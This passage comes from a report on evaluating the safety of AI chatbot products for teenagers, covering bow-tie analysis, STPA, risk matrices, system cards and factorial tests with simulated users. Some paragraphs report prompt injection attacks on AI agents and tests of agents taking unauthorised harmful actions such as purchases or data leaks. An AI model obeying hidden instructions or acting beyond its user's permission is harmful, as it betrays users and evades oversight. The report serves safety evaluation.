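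Many of the barriers limited what the agent could do. Fifteen developers restricted it to predetermined actions or responses, eight limited its tools, and seven required a person to approve or revise its actions. Fourteen had the agent's work checked, often by another AI model. One developer used a disclaimer as a barrier and called it "a crappy solution".

Seventeen of the 35 worried that the barriers were inconsistent, often because they also ran on language models. One described adding such a check as "introducing another point of failure". If the agent and its checker run on the same model, the analyst should mark that model in the bow-tie the same way as the shared age label.

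Fifteen developers also said they had limited ownership of risks from parts that other teams had built or that they saw as outside their job. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but the tool's owners didn't consider fixing it a priority. A bow-tie could help if it listed the person responsible for each barrier, since someone would notice a barrier with no name beside it.

The study doesn't show whether bow-ties made any of these products safer. Lee and colleagues used them mainly to get developers talking about their barriers, and didn't compare them with another method. All the developers worked at one company and already had experience with such risks, and a less experienced team might fill in much less of the diagram.

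### From one event to a whole system

A bow-tie covers only one of the many events a company has to worry about. Probabilistic risk assessment combines many such diagrams into an estimate of risk for a whole system. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely different sequences of failures are to damage a reactor's core.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for AI. Assessors work forwards from a system's abilities and backwards from possible harms, then rate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The method favours breadth over precision, on the principle that asking the right question matters more than the quality of the answer.

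Broad bands are better suited to decisions that depend on large differences. If each band covers a factor of ten, an assessor would probably notice the difference between 1 and 34 events per 1,000 requests. But 22 and 34 could easily fall into the same band, so the workbook wouldn't help the company decide whether to improve the age label.

The framework also includes a step that a bow-tie lacks, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspect interaction analysis. The aspects are a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings it works with, and the areas of life it affects. Assessors ask whether any two of these together could open a new path to harm, increase an existing risk, or turn it into a different kind of risk.

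The same questions apply to the parts of a product. In the invented app, adult stories and a weak age label together open a path that wouldn't exist if the chatbot refused such stories to everyone. The share button increases the harm by adding readers. Daily reminders may change the kind of harm, because a teenager who returns to the same character every evening may become attached to it. The barriers against one upsetting story would do little about attachment, so the company should draw another bow-tie for it.

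Four parts make only six pairs, which a team could discuss in an afternoon. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest listing known and imagined threats instead of going through every possibility. That is practical, but finding the larger combinations again depends on what someone can imagine.

The wider field is also weak at measuring combinations after finding them. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. They argue that companies should work out the path to harm before estimating its steps, because the path shows which steps are connected. The chatbot example supports this, since its failure rates were all correct and the error came entirely from how the analyst thought they were connected.

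### Bow-tie analysis and STPA on the same product

A medical study compared the two methods directly. Doctors use a thin metal guidewire to place a tube in a large vein, and occasionally they forget to take the wire out. One hospital reported this in 1 of 3,291 procedures. Chatzimichailidou, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of the Bow‐Tie and STAMP Approaches*, applied a bow-tie and STPA separately to this problem and then combined the results. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.)

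STPA identified 21 unsafe control actions, such as removing the wire only after surgery, and produced a list of safety requirements. The bow-tie already covered several of the requirements, including practice on simulators and fewer interruptions. It missed others that concerned the doctor's condition, such as health checks and asking a colleague for advice when feeling unwell or unsure. However, Chatzimichailidou and colleagues found the bow-tie better for seeing who was responsible for each barrier and what kept it working.

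The comparison of requirements started from STPA's list, so it couldn't show what STPA had missed. The procedure also has one main controller, the anaesthetist, whereas the invented app has several, run by different teams. STPA's advantage could be larger for the app, because more of its problems lie in messages between the parts.

In the app, analysts using STPA would trace a wrong label to the missing message from the chatbot to the account service, which the bow-tie shows only as part of a 10% failure rate. They would also find that the feed could show teenagers a sexual story that an adult shared, much like the thirty-year-old's diet plan. The bow-tie excludes this case because its central event is worded to require that a minor receive something from the chatbot. Analysts using the bow-tie would have to think of drawing a second diagram themselves to cover it.

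The bow-tie is better than STPA at showing how much protection is left. An STPA analyst could discover that the reminders, the feed and the parental alerts all use the account label. But STPA wouldn't show that three-quarters of the affected teenagers have the wrong label, or that turning on a mediocre filter for everyone does more good than perfecting it for teen accounts.

A bow-tie is also much quicker to draw. The developers at IBM each completed one during an interview that lasted about an hour and covered other topics too, while Google's STPA analyses took days or weeks of engineers' time. The comparison is a little unfair, because one bow-tie covers only one event, and filling it with measured failure rates would take much longer than drawing it.

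For a new product, the company should start with STPA, because a control diagram can reveal events that nobody has thought of and information that several parts share. It could then draw a bow-tie for each of the few worst hazards, using the control diagram to check which barriers depend on the same message or label. After that, it can measure the failure rates and decide what to repair.

A team with a product already in use and one urgent worry could sensibly reverse the order, drawing the bow-tie first and then using STPA on whatever several barriers share. In the app, that would mean asking who can change the age label, what evidence they get and how quickly a change reaches the other parts. The answers might lead to a repair that the bow-tie doesn't suggest, such as letting the conversation check correct the label. Correcting the label would turn on the teen rules, the teen filter and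 the reminder block, instead of stopping one story at a time.

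## What current AI evaluations measure and how they combine scores

A company gets most of the failure rates needed for a bow-tie diagram from safety tests. Many tests send fixed prompts to the model alone. Others check one safeguard, such as a filter, and a few test the whole product through an ordinary account. A product's rating depends on which tests are included and how their results are combined.

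### What each kind of test can see

In a model test, researchers send a prepared set of prompts to the model and grade its replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives a separate score for each kind of content. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the score for sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI could see from these scores where the model had improved, and could run the same prompts on the next version.

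But a fixed prompt contains only what its author put in it. If a tester sent the fifteen-year-old's request to the invented app's model, labeled "adult", the test would leave out the false birth year, the classmates reading the thread and the next morning's reminder.

A test of one safeguard, such as NIST's tests of age estimation software, measures how often that safeguard fails. According to Neumann and Singh, researchers who test a filter or a system prompt mostly leave the other components unchanged to isolate its effect. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the filter may receive a different mix of material in the finished product. In the app, the filter matters only for replies that got past the model's own rules, and those may be the hardest to recognise.

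In a whole-product test, testers open accounts and use the product as customers would. They can find failures that no test of the model could reveal, such as a parental alert that never arrives. However, the results go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teen account and found several weaknesses, including delayed enforcement. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* notes that this test predates ChatGPT for Teens and can't establish how the current product performs. Such tests also take a lot of work. The Youth AI Safety Institute relies on human experts for its assessments and hopes to automate more of them. Audits that cover a whole system, or the organisation that runs it, are still uncommon in AI.

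A model's safety results can depend on whether it is tested alone or as part of a product. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when tested alone. A company building its own chatbot on the model needs the result for the model alone, while a parent whose child uses claude.ai needs the result for that product.

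### The four product parts in one system card

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how unevenly model tests can cover a product. OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards because it wants the model itself to meet its safety bar. The card's tests of safety, mental health and agent behaviour cover the four parts of a product as follows.

| Part of the product | What these tests measure | What they don't measure |
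|---|---|---|
| Identity | Replies to users under 18, with the teen protections already on | How often an account gets the right age label |
| Content policy | Harmful requests in text and images, attempts to get around the rules, and six categories of content for teenagers | How much of the remaining harmful output the product's filters catch |
| Distribution | Whether an AI agent sends messages or data to outsiders without permission | Who sees a chat after a user shares it |
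| Engagement design | Whether replies encourage emotional reliance, including in long conversations with simulated users | Whether reminders to take a break work |

Content policy gets by far the most attention. The card also describes break reminders and tools for parents as an extra layer of protection for teenagers, but the accompanying scores measure the model's replies.

This emphasis is reasonable in a document about a model, but it makes the card weak evidence that ChatGPT as a whole is safe for teenagers.

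### A review of 791 measures

Academic researchers have concentrated on the model too. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They screened 1,618 computing research papers and took the measures from 257 of them. For each measure, they recorded which part of the system it examined and what harm it was supposed to warn about.

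They found that 57% of the measures examined the model and 43% examined its output, and some examined both. A quarter examined how people interact with the output. Few covered a full system, and most of those measured environmental impacts such as energy use.

Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a component's measurement to a harm users experienced. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's completions that contain offensive language. A high score is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't measure whether anyone read the offensive text or how it affected them.

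Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. A team using any of the others to decide whether a gap was tolerable would have to set its own limit.

The main search covered papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, so most of the measures predate today's chatbots. Nearly half concern fairness, and the review doesn't include companies' unpublished tests. A component's score could also predict harm even if no one has checked whether it does. Companies can check this more easily than academics because they have both the test scores and the user reports.

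### Finding out what happened, but not why

Neumann and Singh want auditors to study the *cascade*, their term for how each component changes what the next one receives. Components can strengthen, weaken or cancel each other's effects. In their workplace chatbot example, an employee's passing stress ended in a formal report. Someone testing the whole product would see that the company had filed a report but wouldn't know whether the database had supplied misleading messages or the classifier had overreacted to reasonable ones, and the two faults need different repairs.

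Outside testers may also miss a component that activates only under certain conditions, such as the crisis plan in this example. They may mistake a filter, a queue of human reviewers and a customer's own settings for a single moderation service.

Neumann and Singh propose tracking data as it passes between components and evaluating how the system changes under different configurations. This would help a company find the cause of a failure. They don't carry out such an audit themselves. An outside auditor might need records from several companies. Publishing the details could also help attackers, for example by revealing the system prompt they need to get around, so Neumann and Singh suggest disclosing those details selectively.

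Whole-product tests are still necessary, because a company has to know about a harm before it can trace the cause. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work by Barocas and others that distinguishes tests of the whole system, which reveal harms in use, from tests of components, which help find the causes.

### From many replies to one score

Testers usually combine hundreds of replies into a single score before anyone rates the product. OpenAI combines replies in different ways within the same system card. For mental health conversations with simulated users, it reports the percentage of the model's messages that comply with its policies, so a conversation with one dangerous reply out of 50 would score 98%.

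When attackers make several attempts, OpenAI uses a much stricter standard and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help every time. The number of attempts also matters for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks on average. On a separate set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks differed, but even a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

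The average is useful for comparing two models, but the stricter count is better for estimating what happens to a teenager who keeps rewording the same request until the chatbot agrees.

An average also doesn't show who the failures affect. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each disclose a crisis ten times, and a chatbot recognises 95% of the disclosures. If its misses are random, it will almost certainly recognise at least one disclosure from every teenager. It would also score 95% if it missed every disclosure from 50 teenagers because they use slang it doesn't recognise, but those 50 would never get help from it.

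### How the Youth AI Safety Institute rates a product

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT for Teens, describes its general method in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. It first asks the company for information, then lists every feature that needs evaluation and writes a test plan for the product. Its researchers pose as curious, vulnerable and provocative teenagers. They often repeat a prompt because a chatbot may answer differently the next time.

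Where possible, they use accounts registered to children or teenagers, with the protections for that age turned on. This is much closer to real use than a model test, but the age label is correct from the start. The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens was an exception because it included accounts with a false age.

The researchers rate each product against eight principles, which include keeping children safe, using data responsibly and supporting human connection. They give special weight to "Red Lines", categories of harm in which a failure can cause extreme and often irreversible damage. There are currently five:

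- suicide and self-harm
- sexual exploitation
- dangerous substances
- beliefs that reflect impaired reality
- disordered eating

The institute's current minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%. It bases this figure on clinical guidance and expert advice, and may change it. A product that falls short of the minimum can still pass by chance. For example, a product that misses 7% of disclosures on average would pass a test with 200 disclosures about one time in six.

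Choosing such a standard may be harder than testing against it, according to Bruce Reed, who leads the institute and was interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Reed argued that people don't trust AI companies to decide what is acceptable for children. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, and its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

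For each harm they document, the researchers judge how serious the consequences would be and how likely the harm is, then look up the risk in a table. The institute's version has five levels of likelihood, but neighbouring levels that always get the same rating share a column here.

| Consequence | Unlikely | Infrequent or occasional | Probable or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
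| Significant | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Considerable | Low | Moderate | High |
| Limited | Minimal | Low | Moderate |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Low |

The researchers describe the overall rating as a judgment rather than the output of a formula, so it isn't an average of the ratings for the eight principles. A severe harm that happens often enough to matter determines the rating, however well the product does elsewhere. The researchers also consider how many young people use the product and whether a family can turn off a harmful feature.

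### What happens when nobody lists the combined harm

The institute is right not to average its ratings, because good ratings on principles such as data protection could then offset a severe failure on child safety. Suppose a chatbot gets the best rating, Minimal, on seven principles but Unacceptable on child safety, because it often encourages suicidal teenagers to kill themselves. If Minimal counts as 1 and Unacceptable as 5, the average is (7 × 1 + 5) / 8 = 1.5, halfway between Minimal and Low.

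Rating each harm separately avoids this mistake, but it works only for harms that someone has listed. These are illustrative ratings for the invented social app.

| Harm | Consequence | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager with an adult label gets a strict diet plan and soon gives it up | Limited | Occasional | Low |
| Daily reminders make a user anxious about missing a Spanish lesson | Limited | Probable | Moderate |
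| A teenager gets a strict diet plan, follows it because of daily reminders and becomes seriously ill | Severe | Infrequent | Unacceptable |

If one team tests diet advice and another tests reminders, they may list only the first two harms, so the app's worst rating is Moderate. Using the worst rating instead of the average doesn't help, because the worst harm isn't on the list. Once someone adds it, the table gives a sensible rating. An assessor could use STPA scenarios to find such harms before rating anything.

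Experienced assessors may take some combinations of gaps into account without listing them. In March 2026, Common Sense Media rated Claude Moderate overall, although the product is for adults only and relies on users to report their own age. It rated Grok's app, which had a similar gap, Unacceptable, probably in part because a teenager who got past the age question found much worse content. Judging an age check by the content behind it would be sensible, but readers can't tell from the ratings how much the combination counted.

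### Criticism of risk matrices

Engineers call a table of likelihood and severity a *risk matrix*. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that these tables can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He thought they could be worse than useless when rarer harms tend to be more severe, which is common.

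The institute's table has the first problem. A severe harm is rated Unacceptable whether it is infrequent or expected, so a company could prevent most of the injuries its product causes and keep the same rating. This doesn't matter much to a parent, who should avoid the product in either case, but the company needs a finer measure to decide what to repair.

The institute's description gives no figures for words such as "occasional", so this example of the second problem uses invented numbers. Suppose an "infrequent" harm affects 0.1% to 1% of users a year and an "occasional" one affects 1% to 10%, while a "considerable" harm scores 10 to 100 points for severity and a "significant" one scores 100 to 1,000.

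- **Harm A** affects 0.2% of users and scores 110 points, for an average of 0.22 points per user. The table rates it High.
- **Harm B** affects 9% of users and scores 90 points, for an average of 8.1 points per user. The table rates it Moderate.

Harm B does about 37 times as much damage as Harm A but gets the lower rating. Harm A is 45 times rarer and only slightly more severe, but it gets the higher rating because its severity falls just above a boundary. One could defend a table that puts severe harms first, but such a small difference in severity doesn't justify these ratings.

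Cox also objected that two people could reasonably place the same risk in different cells. Suppose a severe harm affects one in 100,000 teenage users a year. It is unlikely for any one teenager, which makes the risk High. But in a product with 100 million teenage users, it would affect about 1,000 of them a year, so an assessor could call the harm expected and rate the risk Unacceptable. The institute tells its assessors to consider scale but leaves the choice to their judgment.

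Compounding is also hard to study because ratings such as Low and Moderate can't be added together as rates can. A company that knows how often each gap causes harm can add the increases in harm as a first check.

### Why companies still need to test the parts

Component tests have advantages over tests of a whole product. Once someone has written the prompts and an automatic grader, rerunning the tests takes little work. A company can also send the same prompts to an old and a new model on the same day. OpenAI could do this with teen mode on and off to find out whether teen mode or the model update caused the changes the institute saw in ChatGPT's crisis replies.

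Component tests also help identify what to fix. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse at handling some discussions of suicide and self-harm, it could change the claude.ai system prompt and plan further work on the model's training. Someone who had seen only a few bad replies in the app would have known much less about what to fix.

These tests become less useful over time. OpenAI introduced harder prompts, based on real conversations, after its models neared the top score on many older ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that a company can improve its benchmark score without removing the harm the benchmark is meant to measure.

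A component's result can also depend on what surrounds it. OpenAI tested AI agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told them when to ask for the user's approval. It counted how often they took harmful actions the user hadn't authorised, such as making a purchase or leaking data.

| Model | Without the approval policy | With the approval policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
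| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 points |

A team that tested the policy only with GPT-5.6 Sol would greatly overestimate how much it helps with Astra. If the team tested only with Astra instead, it might drop the policy as nearly useless, which would more than double the rate of such failures for customers still using Sol.

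## Designing tests of combinations

OpenAI's test of its approval policy for AI agents was a small *factorial test*, which varies several features together to measure the effect of combining them. The test varied the model and the policy. The policy's effects on the two models differed by 10.4 points, and this difference is the interaction between model and policy. A company can test the parts of a whole product in the same way, though it will usually need many more runs.

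### From a scenario to a test

The features to vary should come from a hazard analysis, because even a small product has too many settings to try them all. Ten on/off settings already allow 1,024 combinations. For the invented social app, STPA produced a scenario in which a fifteen-year-old with an adult label gets a strict diet plan, and daily reminders then urge them to continue. It suggests four features, each with a safe and a risky setting:

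- **Age label:** correct, or wrongly "adult"
- **Content filter:** strict or loose
- **Public sharing:** off, or on, in which case the chatbot replies in a thread where classmates comment
- **Reminders to return:** off, or sent daily

Everything else stays fixed, including the model version. Khlaaf recommends describing the operating conditions a system is designed for before assessing its risks, since a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess at once. The testers might limit this test to English-speaking teenagers who already want to lose weight, in which case the results would apply only to that group.

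Next, the testers need an outcome close to the harm. They can easily grade whether the chatbot refuses the first request, but that reveals little about the danger a week later. Injury is too rare, and a simulated teenager can't be injured. A workable outcome in between is whether, within seven days, the chatbot encourages the teenager to continue the diet after they mention feeling faint. This measure counts teenagers rather than replies, so one dangerous reply still counts even among fifty good ones. It also covers the whole conversation, which Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for any system that keeps a memory.

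A language model then plays the teenager, following a profile and replying to the chatbot. Each run simulates one week. The model's output shouldn't determine whether the teenager comes back after a reminder, because nobody knows if that would be realistic. The testers can instead use the growth team's existing data on how often real users return with and without reminders.

Before the first run, the testers should write down which interactions they will estimate and what failure rate reviewers would tolerate. Four features have eleven possible interactions, counting pairs, triples and all four together. If none of them were real, eleven independent checks at the usual 5% significance level would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. The testers need the limit in advance because the strong claim that tolerable gaps can make an intolerable product depends on what reviewers would have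 accepted before seeing the results. In this example, reviewers accept failure rates up to 5%.

### Sixteen versions of the app

Four features with two settings each give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the app, called cells. These invented results show the percentage of each cell's 1,000 runs that failed.

| Age label and filter | No sharing or reminders | Sharing only | Reminders only | Sharing and reminders |
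|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, strict filter | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Correct label, loose filter | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong label, strict filter | 4% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Wrong label, loose filter | 8% | 9% | 17% | 24% |

The product passes when only one gap is open. The failure rate is 4% with only a wrong label, 2% with only a loose filter, 1% with only sharing and 2% with only reminders, but 24% with all four gaps open. Results like these from a real product would be good evidence for the strong claim.

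The *main effect* of the age label is the average of the eight cells with a wrong label minus the average of the eight with a correct one:

10% − 2% = 8 points.

For the interaction between label and filter, the testers calculate the label's effect separately for each filter and subtract:

- **Loose filter:** 14.5% − 2.5% = 12 points
- **Strict filter:** 5.5% − 1.5% = 4 points
- **Interaction:** 12 − 4 = 8 points

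This is the additive contrast used earlier for combined gaps, averaged over the sharing and reminder settings. The gaps' combined effect is also larger than the product of their separate effects, since a wrong label makes failures 5.8 times as common with the loose filter and 3.7 times as common with the strict one.

A factorial test uses all 16,000 runs to estimate the separate effects of the label, the filter, sharing and reminders. Four separate experiments would each need their own runs and still wouldn't reveal the interaction.

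### Tests with fewer cells

A company can run half of the design, such as the eight cells in which an even number of features have their risky setting. These cells estimate the label's main effect at 8.5 points, close to the true 8. Estimates of the interactions are much less reliable because an eight-cell design can't separate the two interactions in each pair, as NIST explains in its engineering statistics guide. The label-filter interaction is mixed with the sharing-reminders interaction, label-sharing with filter-reminders, and label-reminders with filter-sharing.

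In the example, the full table gives an interaction of 8 points for label and filter and 2 points for sharing and reminders. The eight cells give 10 points for each pair, because each calculation returns the sum of the two interactions. A company that ran only these eight cells might waste months working on the connection between the share button and the reminders.

Four well-chosen extra cells would separate all the pairs involving one feature, such as the age label, from the other pairs. Running all eight remaining cells would separate everything. With simulated users, the full design is usually better, because sixteen cells of 500 runs cost about as much as eight cells of 1,000. Half-size designs make more sense when each cell takes a lot of work, as when human testers need weeks to build a realistic account.

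If the aim is only to find faults, five cells are enough to include every pair of settings. NIST gives such a table for four on/off switches, and mathematicians have proved that no smaller one exists. For the app, the five cells are the version with all four features safe and the four versions with only one safe. Their failure rates are 1%, 3%, 8%, 17% and 9%, so the testers would see a serious fault. But they couldn't work out how much each feature contributed, because five numbers can't separate four main effects and six pairwise interactions.

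Adding a sixth cell, with all four gaps open, would at least show how much each repair reduces failures on its own. The failure rate in that cell is 24%. Correcting the label lowers it to 3%, tightening the filter to 8%, stopping reminders to 9% and turning off sharing to 17%.

### How many features a typical fault involves

Testing every pair of conditions is enough only if faults seldom need three or more conditions at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) presents evidence on this from several kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that took no more than a given number of variables to trigger.

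| Software | One variable | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |

No failure involved a combination of more than six variables. Testing every pair would have missed 3% of the failures in medical devices but 38% in network security software. Kuhn and colleagues therefore consider pairs insufficient for critical systems. Covering larger combinations can take few tests. A program with 34 on/off settings has about 17 billion possible configurations, but 33 tests can include every combination of three settings.

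These figures give some support to the rival view that one gross failure causes most harm, since a single variable triggered about two-thirds of the failures in two of the five cases. But in network security, 83% of failures needed at least two variables. The evidence is only loosely relevant to AI products, because the variables were mostly inputs and settings rather than safeguards, and the failures were program malfunctions rather than harm to people. Ordinary faults also tend to appear every time the conditions are right, so one test per configuration can find them, but a chatbot that gives dangerous encouragement in 17% of runs would probably pass a single test.

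Covering designs work best for the more mechanical parts of a product. They could reveal that parental alerts never arrive for accounts that a parent linked the same day, or that a corrected age label doesn't reach the reminder service. Even then, a failed test contains many combinations that might have caused the failure, and finding the right one usually takes more tests.

### How many runs an interaction needs

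A main effect compares two halves of the data, while an interaction compares four quarters, so its estimate is less precise. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives the formulas for a balanced test with *N* runs:

standard error of a main effect = 2σ / √*N*

standard error of an interaction = 4σ / √*N*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within a cell. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *N* gives

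*N* for a main effect ≈ 31σ² / (main effect)²

*N* for an interaction ≈ 125σ² / (interaction)².

Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times the sample needed for the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the squared term in the denominator shrinks to a quarter, so the test needs sixteen times as many runs as the main effect. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a medical example in which detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 patients and detecting one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

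For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate *p*, the variance σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages about 0.053 across the app's sixteen cells. Detecting the label's 8-point main effect takes about 260 runs. Detecting the 8-point interaction between label and filter takes about 1,030 runs, and detecting the 2-point interaction between sharing and reminders takes about 16,500.

Tests for rare harms need far more users. In the earlier example with reminders and loose diet rules, the four harm rates averaged 3 per 1,000 users, so σ² is about 0.003, and the additive contrast was 2 per 1,000. To detect that contrast, a company would need about 94,000 users, or more than 23,000 in each of the four groups. If every rate were ten times lower, it would need about 940,000. Testers can avoid needing so many users by measuring a more frequent outcome that comes shortly before the harm.

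A test that is too small can miss an interaction or exaggerate its size. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too high. Finding no significant interaction in a small safety test is therefore very weak evidence that gaps don't compound.

The factor of sixteen holds only when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes twelve kinds of interaction, which need different sample sizes. Some product gaps are easier to study than the factor of sixteen suggests. For example, a teen filter might work fully on accounts with the correct label and not at all on others. In a balanced test, the interaction is then twice the filter's average effect, so detecting it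 takes no more runs than detecting the main effect.

### Simulated users in recent tests

Researchers have begun to run large crossed tests with simulated users. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians helped design the conversations and wrote 106 starting scenarios. When a chatbot refused or suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. They also ran the scenarios with and without a system prompt that gave the teenager's age and told the model to focus on safety.

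Telling the model the user's age in the prompt reduced the overall failure rate on 22 safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate for missing indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A company that relied on this prompt would therefore leave one of the worst problems unaddressed.

The copied conversations show that the user's behaviour matters too. Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 points when the teenager pushed back against a limit. Copying keeps everything before the teenager's reply identical, which removes a lot of noise. But it can compare only conversations in which the chatbot set a limit, so a chatbot that never refuses would be left out.

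Mock and colleagues reached the chatbots through APIs, the connections software developers use, so they didn't test accounts, feeds or reminders. Results can also differ between an API and a chatbot interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that accuracy was 3.4 points higher through an API than through the matching chatbot interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. A model could still be safer through the chatbot interface than through the API, as Claude Mythos 5.1 was on claude.ai.

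Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested eight product configurations through their public interfaces. They combined each configuration with six invented users and two stages of a suicidal crisis, and ran each combination ten times, producing 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots. The companion apps were also much more likely to encourage or explain harmful action when the user had a suicide plan than when the user only had suicidal thoughts, so testing the earlier stage alone would have missed much of the danger.

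The choice of outcome measure made a big difference. GPT-5.5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 48.3% of conversations, but it averaged only 2.1 such behaviours per conversation, compared with 12.0 to 17.4 for the companion apps.

Most of these comparisons can't show which feature caused the harm, because Replika and ChatGPT differ in their models, instructions, memory and much else. But Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI characters on the same model. A company could better isolate each feature's effect by changing one feature at a time in its own product.

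Simulated users don't have to adapt to the chatbot. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a test that replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages to three models, each with three personalities, producing 90,000 replies. Because the scripts were the same, differences between personalities could not come from what the user wrote. But a scripted user can't answer a question or get angry about a refusal, so scripts are better for studying a change in tone than for following a teenager who keeps arguing.

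### How well simulated users match real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulated users with people so far. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. People sent short messages, held back information and got annoyed. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often as people were.

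Results also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that this choice alone changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. That is larger than the 8-point interaction in the app example, so testers should use the same simulator in every cell and repeat part of the test with a different one. The simulators were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English.

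*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from simulators given profiles of real users, including their background and writing style. These simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings in both maths tutoring and document writing. But simply asking for more realism may not work. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to revise one simulator's instructions, some of its behaviour became more human but its overall score got worse.

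None of these three comparisons involved teenagers in a crisis. Mock and colleagues had clinicians judge how realistic their simulated teenagers were, and the clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and a simulator can sound like a teenager without making the decisions a teenager would. Simulated messages may also still be distinguishable from real ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), an AI judge compared 998 real messages with simulated versions and rated the real one more user-like in 63.2% of cases and the simulated one in 11.8%.

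An unrealistic simulator distorts comparisons between cells less than it distorts absolute rates, provided it is wrong by the same amount in every cell, which may not be the case. If simulated teenagers give up too easily after a refusal, the test will underestimate failures mostly in the cells where the filter is strict and refusals are common. The strict filter would then look better than it is, and its interaction with the age label could look larger than it is.

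Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full test with simulators and then having people repeat a small part of it. In the app, adults could play teenagers for 50 simulated weeks in each of the four combinations of label and filter. These 200 weeks would be far too few to confirm an interaction of 8 points, because its standard error would be about 6.5 points. But they would show whether people argue more, reveal less or leave earlier than the simulated teenagers, and the testers could then correct the profiles.

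### Switching off one safeguard at a time

An *ablation* test removes one part of a system and measures what changes. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares chatbots that remember the user with a version that has the same instructions but no information about the user. If the instructions also differed, testers couldn't tell whether a change came from the memory or from being told to personalise.

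In the app, a company could start with all four safeguards in place and remove one at a time. A wrong label would add 3 percentage points to the 1% failure rate, a loose filter 1, sharing 0 and reminders 1. Adding these to the original 1% predicts a failure rate of 6% with all four gaps open, but the true figure is 24%. Ablation takes few tests and shows what each safeguard adds to the current product, but it can't show what happens after two of them fail. A company that can test only a few more combinations should remove together the pairs that its control diagram or bow-tie connects, such as two safeguards that use the same label.

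### Comparisons before and after a launch

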